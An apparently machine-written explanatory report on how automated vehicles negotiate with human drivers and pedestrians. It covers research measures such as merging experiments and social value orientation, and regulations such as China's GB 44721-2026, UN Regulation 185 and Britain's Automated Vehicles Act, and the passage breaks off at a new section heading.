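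Wang, Lu and colleagues tested Class D cooperation in simulation in 2026. In their system, CoSafe, each automated car sends a roadside unit its position, speed, planned path and a processed view of its surroundings. The unit combines these with data from its own sensors and predicts how everyone nearby, including pedestrians and human drivers, will move over the next three seconds. It then checks for collisions, cars running stop signals, deadlocks and stalled cars. The unit sends a car a new path only if the car's plan looks unsafe. It chooses a path that fits with those of the other cars, and the car must follow it.

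The researchers combined CoSafe with seven existing automated driving systems and ran them on InterDrive, a set of simulated traffic scenarios. On average, CoSafe raised the systems' driving scores by 70 percent and reduced safety violations by 88 percent. It also identified unsafe cars with an F3 score of 0.93 out of 1, a measure that weights missed unsafe cars more heavily than false alarms.

These large improvements required no changes to the driving systems. But CoSafe's safety argument assumes that the roadside unit perceives the scene accurately and predicts movements correctly, and that the cars stay close to their assigned paths. Human drivers are likely to be the hardest to predict because they do not send the unit their plans. When an automated car meets an oncoming human driver, the unit can make only the automated car wait.

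## A 2025 method for measuring interaction with human drivers

J3216's cooperation classes don't cover an oncoming driver who has no communication device, so measuring how well an automated vehicle deals with that driver takes a different kind of test. The most direct one puts a person in the other car and records the encounter from both sides. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) reviewed tests of "interaction-aware controllers" and found that engineers seldom run such a test thoroughly. These programs predict how a human driver would respond to each maneuver the vehicle might make, then choose the maneuver that scores best on goals such as safety and comfort.

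Many of these tests use simulated traffic. Some replay recordings of real cars, which can't react even if the automated vehicle cuts in front of them. Others use simulated drivers that do react, but rely on simple models that are known to misrepresent people. Neither kind of test can show whether a human driver would have felt safe. Tests with people have mostly been small or shallow. For example, Sadigh and colleagues introduced one of the most influential of these controllers with a study of eight participants, and systematically analyzed only broad outcomes such as whether the human yielded.

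### Four domains

Scarì and colleagues collected measures from research on how people interact with robots and sorted them into four domains.

| Domain | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | What the encounter does to the human driver | Trust, perceived safety, physical safety, comfort with distances |
| Interaction perception | How the driver interprets the vehicle | Legibility, sociability, subjective ratings |
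| Interaction effort | How hard the driver has to work | Situation awareness, workload, smoothness |
| Interaction ability | What the vehicle can do | Similarity to human movement, task success and time, awareness of humans, autonomy, self-awareness |

To measure interaction effect, researchers can count collisions or intrusions into a safety zone around each car. They can measure perceived safety with questionnaires, heart rate, or a button that drivers press during the encounter. They need to measure comfort with distances separately, because people may want more or less room around an automated vehicle than around a human driver. Trust matters partly because the expectations drivers bring to the encounter affect how they respond.

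In the perception domain, a vehicle is legible if people can infer what it will do next, accurately and with confidence. To test this, researchers ask participants to predict the vehicle's next move and say how sure they are, or ask afterwards how much its behavior surprised them. Sociability means following social conventions. It is among the hardest things to measure because conventions differ from place to place. For example, drivers in Germany customarily let others merge onto a highway, but drivers elsewhere may not.

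In the effort domain, situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. To measure it, researchers can freeze a simulation at a random moment and question the driver about the situation. They can measure workload with questionnaires, pupil size or the driver's performance on a second task. Smoothness is a property of the vehicle's path, such as how much it turns unnecessarily, but jerky or irregular movement takes people more effort to interpret.

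The ability domain includes the measures that engineers already use most, such as the share of merges a vehicle completes and how long they take. Researchers can also compare the vehicle's path with the path a human driver took in the same situation, or check whether two vehicles can both follow their planned paths without a deadlock. Awareness of humans covers detecting and tracking people, predicting what they will do and adapting to it. Self-awareness means that the vehicle recognizes its own faults and limits.

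The framework includes all three parts of interaction competence. Reading other road users comes under awareness of humans, being readable under legibility, and settling who goes when under deadlocks and task success. Autonomy fits less well because its main measure, "neglect tolerance," is how well a vehicle keeps working when its own user ignores it. That has more to do with J3016's division of roles than with anyone outside the vehicle.

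### The merging experiment

Scarì and colleagues tried out the framework with 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator. They compared human drivers with only one automated controller, adapted from one by Sadigh and colleagues, so the results can't show which of two automated controllers is better.

The participants worked in pairs, each with a steering wheel, pedals and a headset that tracked their eyes. One car drove on a single-lane highway while another approached on a ramp. Cruise control set both cars' speeds until the merging lane began, so each encounter started from a controlled position. The drivers then took over. The speed limit was 80 kilometers per hour. After ten practice runs, each participant drove 40 trials: ten in each lane with the other participant and ten in each lane with an automated car.

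The researchers told participants that they would meet only each other, and noise-canceling headphones kept them from talking. The human drivers drove yellow and blue cars, and the automated cars were green and grey. The colors let participants describe differences between the cars afterwards without knowing that any were automated.

The researchers chose at least one measure from each domain:

| Domain | Measure | Automated car compared with a human driver |
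|---|---|---|
| Ability | Collisions | 11 against 3, not a statistically significant difference |
| Ability | Who merged in front | Similar when the participant was on the highway, different when the participant was on the ramp |
| Effort | Time spent looking at the other car | Significantly longer in both lanes |
| Effect | Perceived safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel | Drivers felt safe less often and unsafe more often as the merge ended |
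| Perception | Questionnaire | 13 of 20 noticed that cars of different colors behaved differently |

Several participants found the automated cars' behavior hard to interpret. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do," and another complained of abrupt changes of speed. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, seven said they became more cautious and five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead. Drivers reacted to the same behavior in opposite ways, which makes them harder for the controller to predict.

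Scarì and colleagues consider the controller and a human driver comparable on the ability measures, but the measures of effort, effect and perception all favor meeting a human driver at a merge. An engineer who checked only for collisions and completed merges would have approved the controller and missed its effect on the other driver.

However, "comparable" overstates the result for ability. If collisions were equally likely with both kinds of partner, 14 collisions would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 only about 6 percent of the time. That is just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real difference, so the participants who felt less safe around the automated cars may have been right. The later analysis also excluded the collisions, so the results for gaze and perceived safety omit the worst encounters.

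Longer looks at the other car are an indirect measure of workload. They could mean that drivers were struggling to understand the car, as the researchers assume, or that they had learned from its color to be wary of it. One participant reported using a car's color to predict dangerous behavior and overtaking the car before it happened, so some reactions were to what drivers expected from the color rather than to what the car was doing at the time.

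The simulator had no rear-view mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to look behind them, and the headsets tired them. Network delays may have shifted the cars' positions slightly when the drivers took over. The questionnaire asked about colors, which may have prompted participants to report differences. Most of them were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology, with an average age of about 26, and already knew something about automated vehicles. The researchers had also retuned the controller for their simulator, which may have caused some of its rough driving.

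The framework has no formula for combining the four domains into one score, and Scarì and colleagues did not intend it as a checklist. A robotaxi that waits at a narrow street until nobody is coming would cause few collisions and might make oncoming drivers feel safe, but it would do badly on task success and time. Whether it is better than a bolder robotaxi that sometimes startles people depends on how much weight a city gives each domain.

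### Social value orientation

One participant described the automated cars as "aggressive, reckless." A car can seem aggressive because its software gives little weight to other people's interests, or because it misjudges what they are about to do. Researchers often describe the weight a driver gives to others with social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses it as an angle, θ. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving with this formula:

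U = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

U is the value the driver gives to an outcome, and the driver chooses the action with the highest U. At 0°, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the driver's own payoff counts. At 45° both payoffs count equally, and at 90° only the other person's does. At −45° the driver is competitive and values the other person's loss as much as their own gain.

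Suppose a vehicle and an oncoming driver meet where parked cars narrow the street. Compared with waiting, going first would save the vehicle 4 seconds and delay the other driver by 6 seconds. If waiting has a value of 0, going first has a value of 4 cos θ − 6 sin θ.

| θ | Usual name | Value of going first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | 7.1 | Go |
| 0° | Egoistic | 4 | Go |
| 30° | Between egoistic and prosocial | 0.5 | Go |
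| 45° | Prosocial | −1.4 | Wait |
| 90° | Altruistic | −6 | Wait |

The choice switches where 4 cos θ equals 6 sin θ, so tan θ is 4/6 and θ is about 33.7°. This angle depends on the payoffs. If going first saved the vehicle 6 seconds and delayed the other driver by 4, the switch would come at 56.3°. A prosocial vehicle at 45° would then go first, because it aims for the smallest total delay rather than always yielding.

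Psychologists measure the angle by having people divide money or points between themselves and someone else. In the version described in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), a person makes six choices, each among nine splits. The researchers average the amounts for each side, subtract 50 from both averages, and take the angle whose tangent is the other person's remainder divided by the chooser's. Someone who averages 80 points for themselves and 70 for the other person has remainders of 30 and 20, which give an angle of 33.7°. Angles from 22.45° to 57.15° count as cooperative. On the narrow street, a person at 30° would go and a person at 40° would wait, although both are in that category.

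Drivers can't fill in a questionnaire in traffic, so Schwarting and colleagues estimated their angles from how they moved. The software predicts the path a driver would take at each of many angles, then picks the angle whose path best matches what the driver does. They tested it on 92 merges recorded on a highway in the United States. The baseline prediction treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modeling the drivers as selfish players in a game reduced the error by 5 percent. Giving each driver the best-fitting fixed angle reduced it by 18 percent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 percent.

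These estimates can be unstable as they update. In one merge, the driver in the highway lane at first left no room and appeared egoistic. A few seconds later the driver dropped back to open a gap and appeared more prosocial, then closed up after the merge and appeared egoistic again. People's values are unlikely to change twice in a few seconds, so the driver may instead have noticed the merging car late. The estimated angle is useful for predicting the next few seconds, but it is weak evidence about a driver's character.

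### Why an angle describes a preference and not competence

The formula takes the payoffs as given, but on a real street a vehicle has to estimate them. Suppose the oncoming driver has already pulled in and stopped to let the vehicle through. If the vehicle accepts, it saves 4 seconds and the other driver saves perhaps 3 seconds by avoiding a standoff. Going first now has a value of 4 cos θ + 3 sin θ, which is positive at every angle from 0° to 90°. No degree of consideration for the other driver therefore justifies waiting, and a vehicle that keeps waiting has failed to recognize the offer, though it may look considerate.

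The angle also doesn't describe how well a vehicle carries out its choice. Two vehicles at 45° may both decide to wait, but one may pull in early and clearly while the other stops in the middle of the road. A larger angle within this range means that a vehicle puts more weight on the other person, not that it drives better. Two vehicles at 90° that met on the narrow street could each wait for the other indefinitely.

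Researchers who use the angle have criticized it on other grounds. According to *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a single angle can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about their own. Using the angle also assumes that a driver knows what the other driver wants. On the narrow street, the vehicle can't detect whether the oncoming driver is late for work or about to park.

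Studies also define the payoffs differently, so the same angle doesn't mean the same thing in each. *SocialTraj* (2025), which predicts vehicles' paths, uses the combined payoff of all surrounding vehicles as the "other" side. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) calculates angles moment by moment for a vehicle and a pedestrian, with payoffs that are always positive. Its angles therefore can't fall below 0°, so neither the vehicle nor the pedestrian can appear competitive.

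### Left turns in Shanghai

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, replaced the other driver's payoff with a group payoff, because both drivers share the benefit of avoiding a collision. In their version, an angle of 0° means a driver cares only about making progress and staying on course. At higher angles, the driver gives more weight to keeping the two cars apart. A negative angle means driving in a way that brings them into closer conflict.

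The researchers filmed an intersection in Shanghai from a building during the afternoon rush hour. Drivers turning left there had to cross oncoming traffic, which had priority. From 210 left turns and 801 trips straight through, the researchers extracted 613 encounters between one turning car and one oncoming car, and estimated both drivers' angles in each.

| What the turning driver did | Average angle of turning driver | Average angle of oncoming driver | Turning driver's lead at the start |
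|---|---|---|---|
| Went first, cooperatively | 15° | 3° | 2.8 seconds |
| Went first, competitively | −19° | −2° | 3.5 seconds |
| Yielded | 11° | 1° | None (5.6 seconds behind) |

Going first wasn't necessarily selfish. Drivers who went first cooperatively had a slightly higher average angle than those who yielded, and they took a straighter line through the turn, which kept them farther from the oncoming car.

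The competitive turns were not clearly more dangerous than the cooperative ones, since the time gap between the two cars as their paths crossed did not differ significantly. Competitive drivers seem to have picked moments when they had more room, though the evidence falls slightly short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). In simulations, a competitive turn with a lead of 2.5 seconds ended in a collision. With a lead of 3.5 seconds it was safe, but left a smaller gap than a cooperative turn and gained the driver almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people do it anyway to show that they will not yield.

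In one recorded case, an oncoming driver slowed to let a turning driver through, and the turning driver sped up to accept. The method classed the turning driver as competitive at that moment, although the two were cooperating in the ordinary sense. Once the gap was safe, the turning driver slowed and the estimated angle rose. "Competitive" here describes how one car moves relative to another, so it can include accepting another driver's offer to go first.

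Zhao and colleagues also built software that follows these habits. It uses an angle of 45° by default and switches to −22.5° when the other driver seems cooperative or when it has a lead of more than 3 seconds. They gave this rule to two planners and had each turn left across an endless stream of simulated traffic. The first planner accounted for how its own movements would change what the oncoming driver did. It accepted more offers from cooperative drivers than any other planner in the test. The second predicted the oncoming car's path separately from its own plan. It squeezed into narrow gaps but caused some crashes. Both followed the same rule for when to be competitive, so the difference came from how well they predicted.

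The study covers one maneuver at one intersection, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the patterns hold elsewhere. The 613 encounters are not independent, because each turning driver appears in about three on average.

### Self-driving cars on video

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen instead closely analyzed videos of self-driving cars in real traffic. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts testing the cars from the back seat. The cars had particular trouble deciding when to give way and recognizing when someone was giving way to them.

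In one video, a family of four stands at the curb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The passenger rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

Nobody was hurt, so a count of collisions would miss this encounter. It would still count against the car in other domains, because the family could not tell what the car would do and had good reason to feel unsafe. An angle would also be misleading, because the long stop could look like generosity, even though the family first declined the offer and the car withdrew it just as they accepted.

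Brown (2024) wrote in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by halting in the road, even when another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone was slightly out of place. Brown and two colleagues proposed building a vocabulary of movement from five elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. A car could combine these to make an offer, accept one or show urgency.

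The problem persisted in 2026. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars in the United States that stop at a four-way intersection, take a long time to decide, then start at the same moment as another car and stop again. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who filmed driverless shuttle buses in the same project, adds that human interaction has no "time-out mode," so stopping when uncertain can itself cause problems.

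Videos capture details that a simulator leaves out, but they can't show how often these failures happen. People may be more likely to upload a strange encounter than a dull one, and Brown and colleagues chose to study a few sequences in depth. Scarì and colleagues likewise value this kind of research for its realism but consider it unsuited to systematic evaluation.

### Why studies usually stop at two road users

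The two quantitative studies of human drivers with the richest results both treated traffic as pairs of cars. Scarì and colleagues put two cars on an otherwise empty road. Zhao and colleagues left out turns affected by cyclists or pedestrians, and assumed that a turning driver dealt with only one oncoming car at a time. Neither method could detect customs that involve a line of cars, such as the convoy rule on narrow streets.

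In *Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?*, Bazilinskyy, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked researchers why studies with more road users are so rare. They held a workshop for 15 people at a 2024 conference on vehicle interfaces and collected 19 questionnaires. None of the respondents regularly ran such studies, and nearly half had never taken part in one. About three quarters named the complexity of designing, running and analyzing the studies as a barrier. When asked what they would need, eight mentioned suitable technology and hardware, and four mentioned expertise in methods and a stronger theoretical basis.

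The workshop participants described different obstacles for each kind of research. Studies on real roads are expensive, slow to set up and potentially dangerous, and the results may not carry over to countries with other traffic laws and customs. In virtual reality, each person's behavior changes what the others experience, so no two trials are alike and researchers lose some control over the experiment. Modelers can't simulate a group just by copying one pedestrian, because people in a group may cross when they see someone else step out.

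Signals also become ambiguous when more road users are present. A vehicle display that reads "Walk" is clear to a lone pedestrian, but if three people are waiting on different corners, none of them can be sure who it is for. The number of relationships also grows quickly, from one pair among two road users to ten pairs among five.

Only 19 people responded, and 17 of them were academics. Some had signed up for a workshop on the subject, so they were probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Companies that run robotaxis may face fewer of these obstacles, since their vehicles record encounters with many road users every day, but only two respondents worked in industry.

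## Rules that require driving behavior instead of a level

Regulators can't use a J3016 level to decide whether to allow a robotaxi on public roads, because the level only specifies who does the driving. Industry groups and governments have therefore begun to list what a vehicle must be able to do among other road users and to test whether it can.

### From a competency to a pass mark

A behavioral competency is a specified, testable driving behavior, such as yielding to a pedestrian at a crossing. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* (2021), from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, describes how to choose and test such behaviors. It covers vehicles that an automated driving system (ADS) drives on every trip. Developers divide the driving task into general behaviors, map these to a basic set of competencies, and derive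 a metric for each. A vehicle often needs several competencies at once. To yield to a pedestrian, for example, it also has to stay in its lane and avoid braking so hard that the car behind hits it.

For example, a hypothetical test could use a two-lane street with 12-foot lanes and a crosswalk without signals. The test car approaches at 25 miles per hour, or about 37 feet per second. When it is 150 feet from the crosswalk, a pedestrian dummy leaves the far curb at 4 feet per second. The dummy enters the car's lane after 3 seconds and leaves it after 6. If the car held its speed, it would reach the crosswalk after about 4 seconds, so it has to yield.

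| Question | Metric | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car give way? | Whether it enters the crosswalk before the dummy has left its lane | Never |
| Does it slow down early enough? | Hardest braking | At most 10 feet per second squared, about 0.3 g |
| Does it move on afterward? | Time it stays stopped once its lane is clear | At most 3 seconds |

Without the third criterion, a car that stopped at the crosswalk and stayed there would pass. The limits are matters of judgment, and another tester might allow only gentler braking or a longer wait.

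SAE International calls such tests a "directional indication" of safety performance and a starting point for further assessment. That modest claim seems right, since a car that passes this test has shown only that it can yield to one adult on an otherwise empty street.

### China's mandatory standard

China has made requirements of this kind a condition for selling a vehicle. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 sets safety requirements for automated driving systems and takes effect on July 1, 2027, replacing a voluntary standard from 2024. Two national standards bodies approved it on July 30, 2026, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced it on August 4. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard.

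According to the ministry's announcement in 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the standard covers only passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It excludes automated parking, for which the ministry has drafted separate rules. But 殷 and 龚 (2026) report in *告别单一里程竞赛 安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* that the standard still applies to a parking function if it works together with the system that drives on the road.

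Two general requirements govern the rest. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver who is performing the driving task, and it must not create unreasonable risks for its users or for other road users. The standard then sets requirements for driving in various scenarios, and inspectors check a vehicle in three ways:

- They review whether the manufacturer can manage safety from design through to vehicles already on the road.
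- They examine its safety file, which contains the evidence for this particular system.
- An independent laboratory confirms what the system can do, using track, road and simulation tests.

Each kind of test has its own national standard. The standards are voluntary, but the laboratories must use them for the confirmation tests.

Some of the requirements go beyond avoiding collisions. Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that its test scenarios include electric bicycles, which makes it better suited to Chinese streets than the international rules are. Sun also said that when a vehicle can't continue, a Level 3 vehicle should aim to stop at the roadside and a Level 4 vehicle should aim to reach a safe area, in both cases without obstructing traffic. The Waymo cars that stopped in their lanes during San Francisco's power outage would have missed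 this target, even if they met J3016's definition of Level 4.

Local rules cover the fleet as well as the vehicle. Since October 30, 2026, Shanghai has required companies testing driverless vehicles to send staff to an immobilized one within 15 minutes. Each vehicle needs its own remote safety officer, although the city may let one officer cover up to three. Limiting the number of vehicles per officer would make a backlog of requests like the one in San Francisco much less likely.

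China is also preparing a separate test of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. In August 2026, the legislature published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would require vehicles with automated driving to pass this test before they go on sale. If a vehicle broke a traffic law while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation unless it could prove that the automation was not involved. The police ministry released its draft of the test methods for public comment on September 3. Neither draft is in force, but together they would cover the type of failure behind Waymo's school bus recall, in which a car did something sensible that a fixed rule forbade.

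### What China's levels still decide

China's own classification of driving automation, GB/T 40429-2021, took effect in March 2022 and remains current. Like J3016, it has six levels, and the system performs the entire driving task from Level 3 upward. Some of the names differ. Level 0 is "emergency assistance" and Level 2 is "combined driver assistance," according to *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?*, a 2021 article reposted by 天天值得买 (2026). The two schemes differ mostly in emphasis, because both put emergency braking at Level 0.

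A vehicle's level under this classification determines whether the new safety standard applies and what it requires. At Level 3, for example, the system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. Sun said it must check that the driver is in the seat and belted, and monitor at least two signs of inattention, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, in cycles of no more than 30 seconds. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). J3016 allows for such a stop at Level 3 but doesn't require it.

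In China, a vehicle's level identifies which test it has to take, and the test determines whether it drives well enough.

The level may soon matter to people outside the vehicle too. In October 2026, the ministry proposed allowing vehicles with Level 3 or higher systems to have blue-green lamps that light up automatically whenever the system is driving. A pedestrian would then know that software was in control, but not whether it had detected anyone waiting to cross.

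### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted two documents on automated driving. They are meant to give countries common safety requirements and a shared way to validate vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws. The other is UN Regulation 185, which allows countries that apply it to recognize each other's approvals.

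The two differ in legal status. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an expected start date about a month after the vote, but this was too early for Regulation 185. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries of the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day at the end of January 2027.

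The draft global regulation's central principle closely resembles China's. A system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver," according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and make a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle can drive safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also monitor vehicles after release. China's standard has the same core requirements and adds more detailed ones for each level.

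Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation 185 comes closest to a rule about interaction, because it concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. In May 2026, experts proposed clearer guidance on it. Under the revision, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the paragraph allows normal interaction, such as joining a highway from a ramp, even if this "may technically require" something of other road users. Without that clarification, a cautious manufacturer might have programmed its vehicle never to make anyone else slow down, and the vehicle might then never merge in dense traffic.

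The paragraph also gives an approval authority grounds to object to the hypothetical robotaxi that waits at a narrow street until nobody is coming. "Unreasonable" leaves much to judgment, as "appropriate" does in J3016. But the authority has to decide whether a disruption is unreasonable before it approves a vehicle, whereas J3016 has no procedure for deciding what is appropriate.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

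Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which doesn't use levels, a vehicle can be authorized as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The act requires an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, which is more realistic than requiring no risk.

Ministers must also prepare a statement of safety principles. Its aims are that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads will be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim covers a gap in the first, because a vehicle could match a careful driver on every maneuver and still make traffic as a whole more dangerous, for instance if impatient drivers kept overtaking it.

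The government began collecting evidence for the principles in June 2025 and planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. If that timetable holds, the standard will not apply to full authorizations before then.

| Rule | Covers | Comparison driver | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and 4 passenger and goods vehicles | Qualified and attentive | Issued, takes effect July 1, 2027 |
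| UN Global Technical Regulation | Vehicles with an ADS | Competent and careful | Adopted June 2026, needs national laws |
| UN Regulation 185 | Vehicles with an ADS | Competent and careful | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Vehicles authorized as self-driving | Careful and competent | Passed, full implementation planned for late 2027 |

### Adding road users to a test

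A standard's general requirements are only as demanding as the scenarios that testers choose. In Singapore, a vehicle must pass a set of scenarios before it may run trials without a safety driver. *Guidelines for evaluation of complex multi agent test scenarios* (Garcia Guerra and Teng, 2023) reports that most of these scenarios involved one other road user or none. Testers made them harder by using extreme values, such as a faster walking speed for a pedestrian. But many serious crashes and near misses happen at ordinary speeds, when several road users get in each other's way or one event leads to another.

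Guidelines written for Singapore's national test center for automated vehicles list elements that can make a scenario complex: the road layout, signs and signals, roadworks, people directing traffic, vehicles, pedestrians, loose objects and the weather. For each element, the tester asks which of the vehicle's functions it strains. A single element may be enough to make a scenario complex.

Applied to the invented crosswalk test, the method might produce these additions:

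| Addition | Function under strain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A van parked beside the crosswalk | Perception | It hides the pedestrian until late |
| A pedestrian who stops halfway | Prediction | The car can't assume that they will continue or stay put |
| A motorcycle close behind the car | Decision-making | Hard braking protects the pedestrian but endangers the rider |

Garcia Guerra and Teng also applied the guidelines to five situations based on incidents on Singapore's roads. In one, a pedestrian with a stroller crosses where they shouldn't. In another, a car suddenly changes lanes beside a work zone. In a third, a vehicle swerves out of the lane, and the car behind has to respond to a braking vehicle that had been hidden from it.

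This is an improvement because it directs testers toward the situations that cause harm, but the number of cases grows quickly. With five car speeds, four walking speeds and three starting distances, the crosswalk test has 60 versions. Adding a cyclist with three possible speeds and four possible positions raises this to 720, and adding an oncoming car with the same number of options raises it to 8,640. Testers can run all of these in simulation, but only some of them on a track.

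Adding road users to a test also doesn't necessarily make it more interactive. Dummies that follow a fixed program can't react to the car, and neither can replayed traffic in a simulation, so adding more of them doesn't create two-way interaction. The test groups in *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范*, a draft track-test standard for Beijing from 北京市市场监督管理局, emphasize the car's response to other road users. One group covers recognizing and responding to pedestrians, motor vehicles and bicycles, and another covers responding to the movements of surrounding vehicles. None of the headings mentions settling who goes first.

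### Situations missing from the list

No list of competencies can include everything that happens on a road. A vehicle might yield at crosswalks, merge and pass roadworks in every test, then meet a funeral procession, a man herding geese, or two familiar situations at once. The tests also don't cover later changes to the vehicle. A software release introduced Waymo's school bus fault when the cars were already in service, so a test before launch would not have found it.

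The general requirements apply even where no test exists, so a manufacturer can't defend a dangerous vehicle by pointing out that no test covered the situation. The safety case also makes the manufacturer responsible for looking for gaps. 殷 and 龚 explain that companies in China will have to describe how their systems handle extreme conditions and events beyond the systems' abilities. Test mileage, which companies have used to advertise their progress, becomes only supporting evidence because it measures how much a system has been tested, not whether it is safe.

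This moves much of the work to the company seeking approval, which has an interest in finding its own vehicle safe. China's independent tests provide a check, but they can cover only a small part of the claims in the safety file.

Monitoring after release is the best way to deal with faults that appear later, but it is also the slowest, because someone has to encounter the fault on the road first. The UN rules already require monitoring, and China is drafting a standard for reporting safety events to a national platform. The UN rules can also change. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls them the start of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). In November 2026, China, the European Union, the United States and four other governments asked for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts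 due by January 2029.

### What a pass conceals

Suppose two cars take the crosswalk test. The first starts braking 130 feet from the crosswalk and stops 15 feet short of it, decelerating steadily at about 5.8 feet per second squared. The second holds its speed until it is 80 feet away, then brakes at about 9.6 feet per second squared and stops 10 feet short. Both stay under the limit of 10, so both pass if they then move off promptly.

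A pedestrian would notice the difference, because the second car keeps coming at full speed for almost two seconds after the person has stepped into the road. Many people would stop or jump back. A measure of perceived safety would probably capture this reaction, but the pass criteria don't, because the test uses a dummy that keeps walking.

Passing a test is also weak evidence against rare failures. A car that fails to yield on average once in 20 approaches would still complete 20 test runs without a failure about 36 percent of the time.

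A minimum standard doesn't help a buyer or a city choose between two approved robotaxis, and a company gains nothing in the test by braking earlier than the limit requires. Regulators can fairly reply that they never meant to rank vehicles. The Chinese ministry describes its standard as a baseline for entering the market, and a minimum is useful even if it doesn't show which vehicles exceed it.

### The human in the comparison

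China, the United Nations and Britain all compare the vehicle with a good human driver, which requires a measure of how well such a person drives. Crash statistics don't isolate good drivers, because they cover all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and impaired or distracted drivers account for 40 of those crashes but only 10 million of the miles. The remaining drivers, who are unimpaired and attentive, have 60 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 67 per 100 million. An automated system with 80 crashes per 100 million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than an unimpaired, attentive one. A system with 80 percent fewer crashes than average, the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reported in 2025, would be safer than both in this example.

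For emergencies, regulators can replace the statistics with a model driver. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes one who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after judging that a car cutting in is dangerous. If this driver could have avoided a collision, the automated vehicle should avoid it too. This gives engineers a number to test against, but only because the right response to such an emergency is clear.

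The right response is much less clear when two drivers have to settle who goes first. The drivers in Southampton who went first from the blocked side may have been inconsiderate, or they may have been waved through, and the two cases can't be told apart by reaction time.

British courts have long handled this kind of question without a numerical threshold. Dangerous and careless driving are both defined by how far someone's driving falls below that of a competent and careful driver, which the court decides from the facts of each case. This is easier for a court, which judges an encounter that has already happened, than for an authority approving a vehicle, which has to judge thousands in advance.

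Garcia Guerra and Teng also discuss a "replacement test" proposed by the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, which a machine passes if it can successfully take a human's place in a particular task. To apply the idea to one narrow street, a city could film a few hundred human drivers there at rush hour, record how long they wait and how often someone has to brake hard or back up, and require a robotaxi to do no worse than most of them. This standard would be measurable, but it would reflect the typical driver on that street, who is not necessarily careful.

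## Proposals for grading social and multi-agent competence

A minimum standard does not show which of two approved vehicles deals better with other people. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several ways to describe or grade that skill, including a numbered scale modeled loosely on J3016. The researchers disagree about what to rate, so the same vehicle can receive very different ratings.

A hypothetical Level 4 robotaxi reliably detects everything around it and talks fluently with its passenger. It learned to drive in simulation alongside many copies of itself, and the copies developed a convention that whoever reaches a narrow stretch first goes first. On the road, an oncoming human driver reaches a row of parked cars first, pulls into a gap and waves the robotaxi through. The robotaxi waits because, under the copies' convention, the other car should go first. It explains the delay to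 its passenger and offers to let them out at the corner.

### Levels of multi-agent learning

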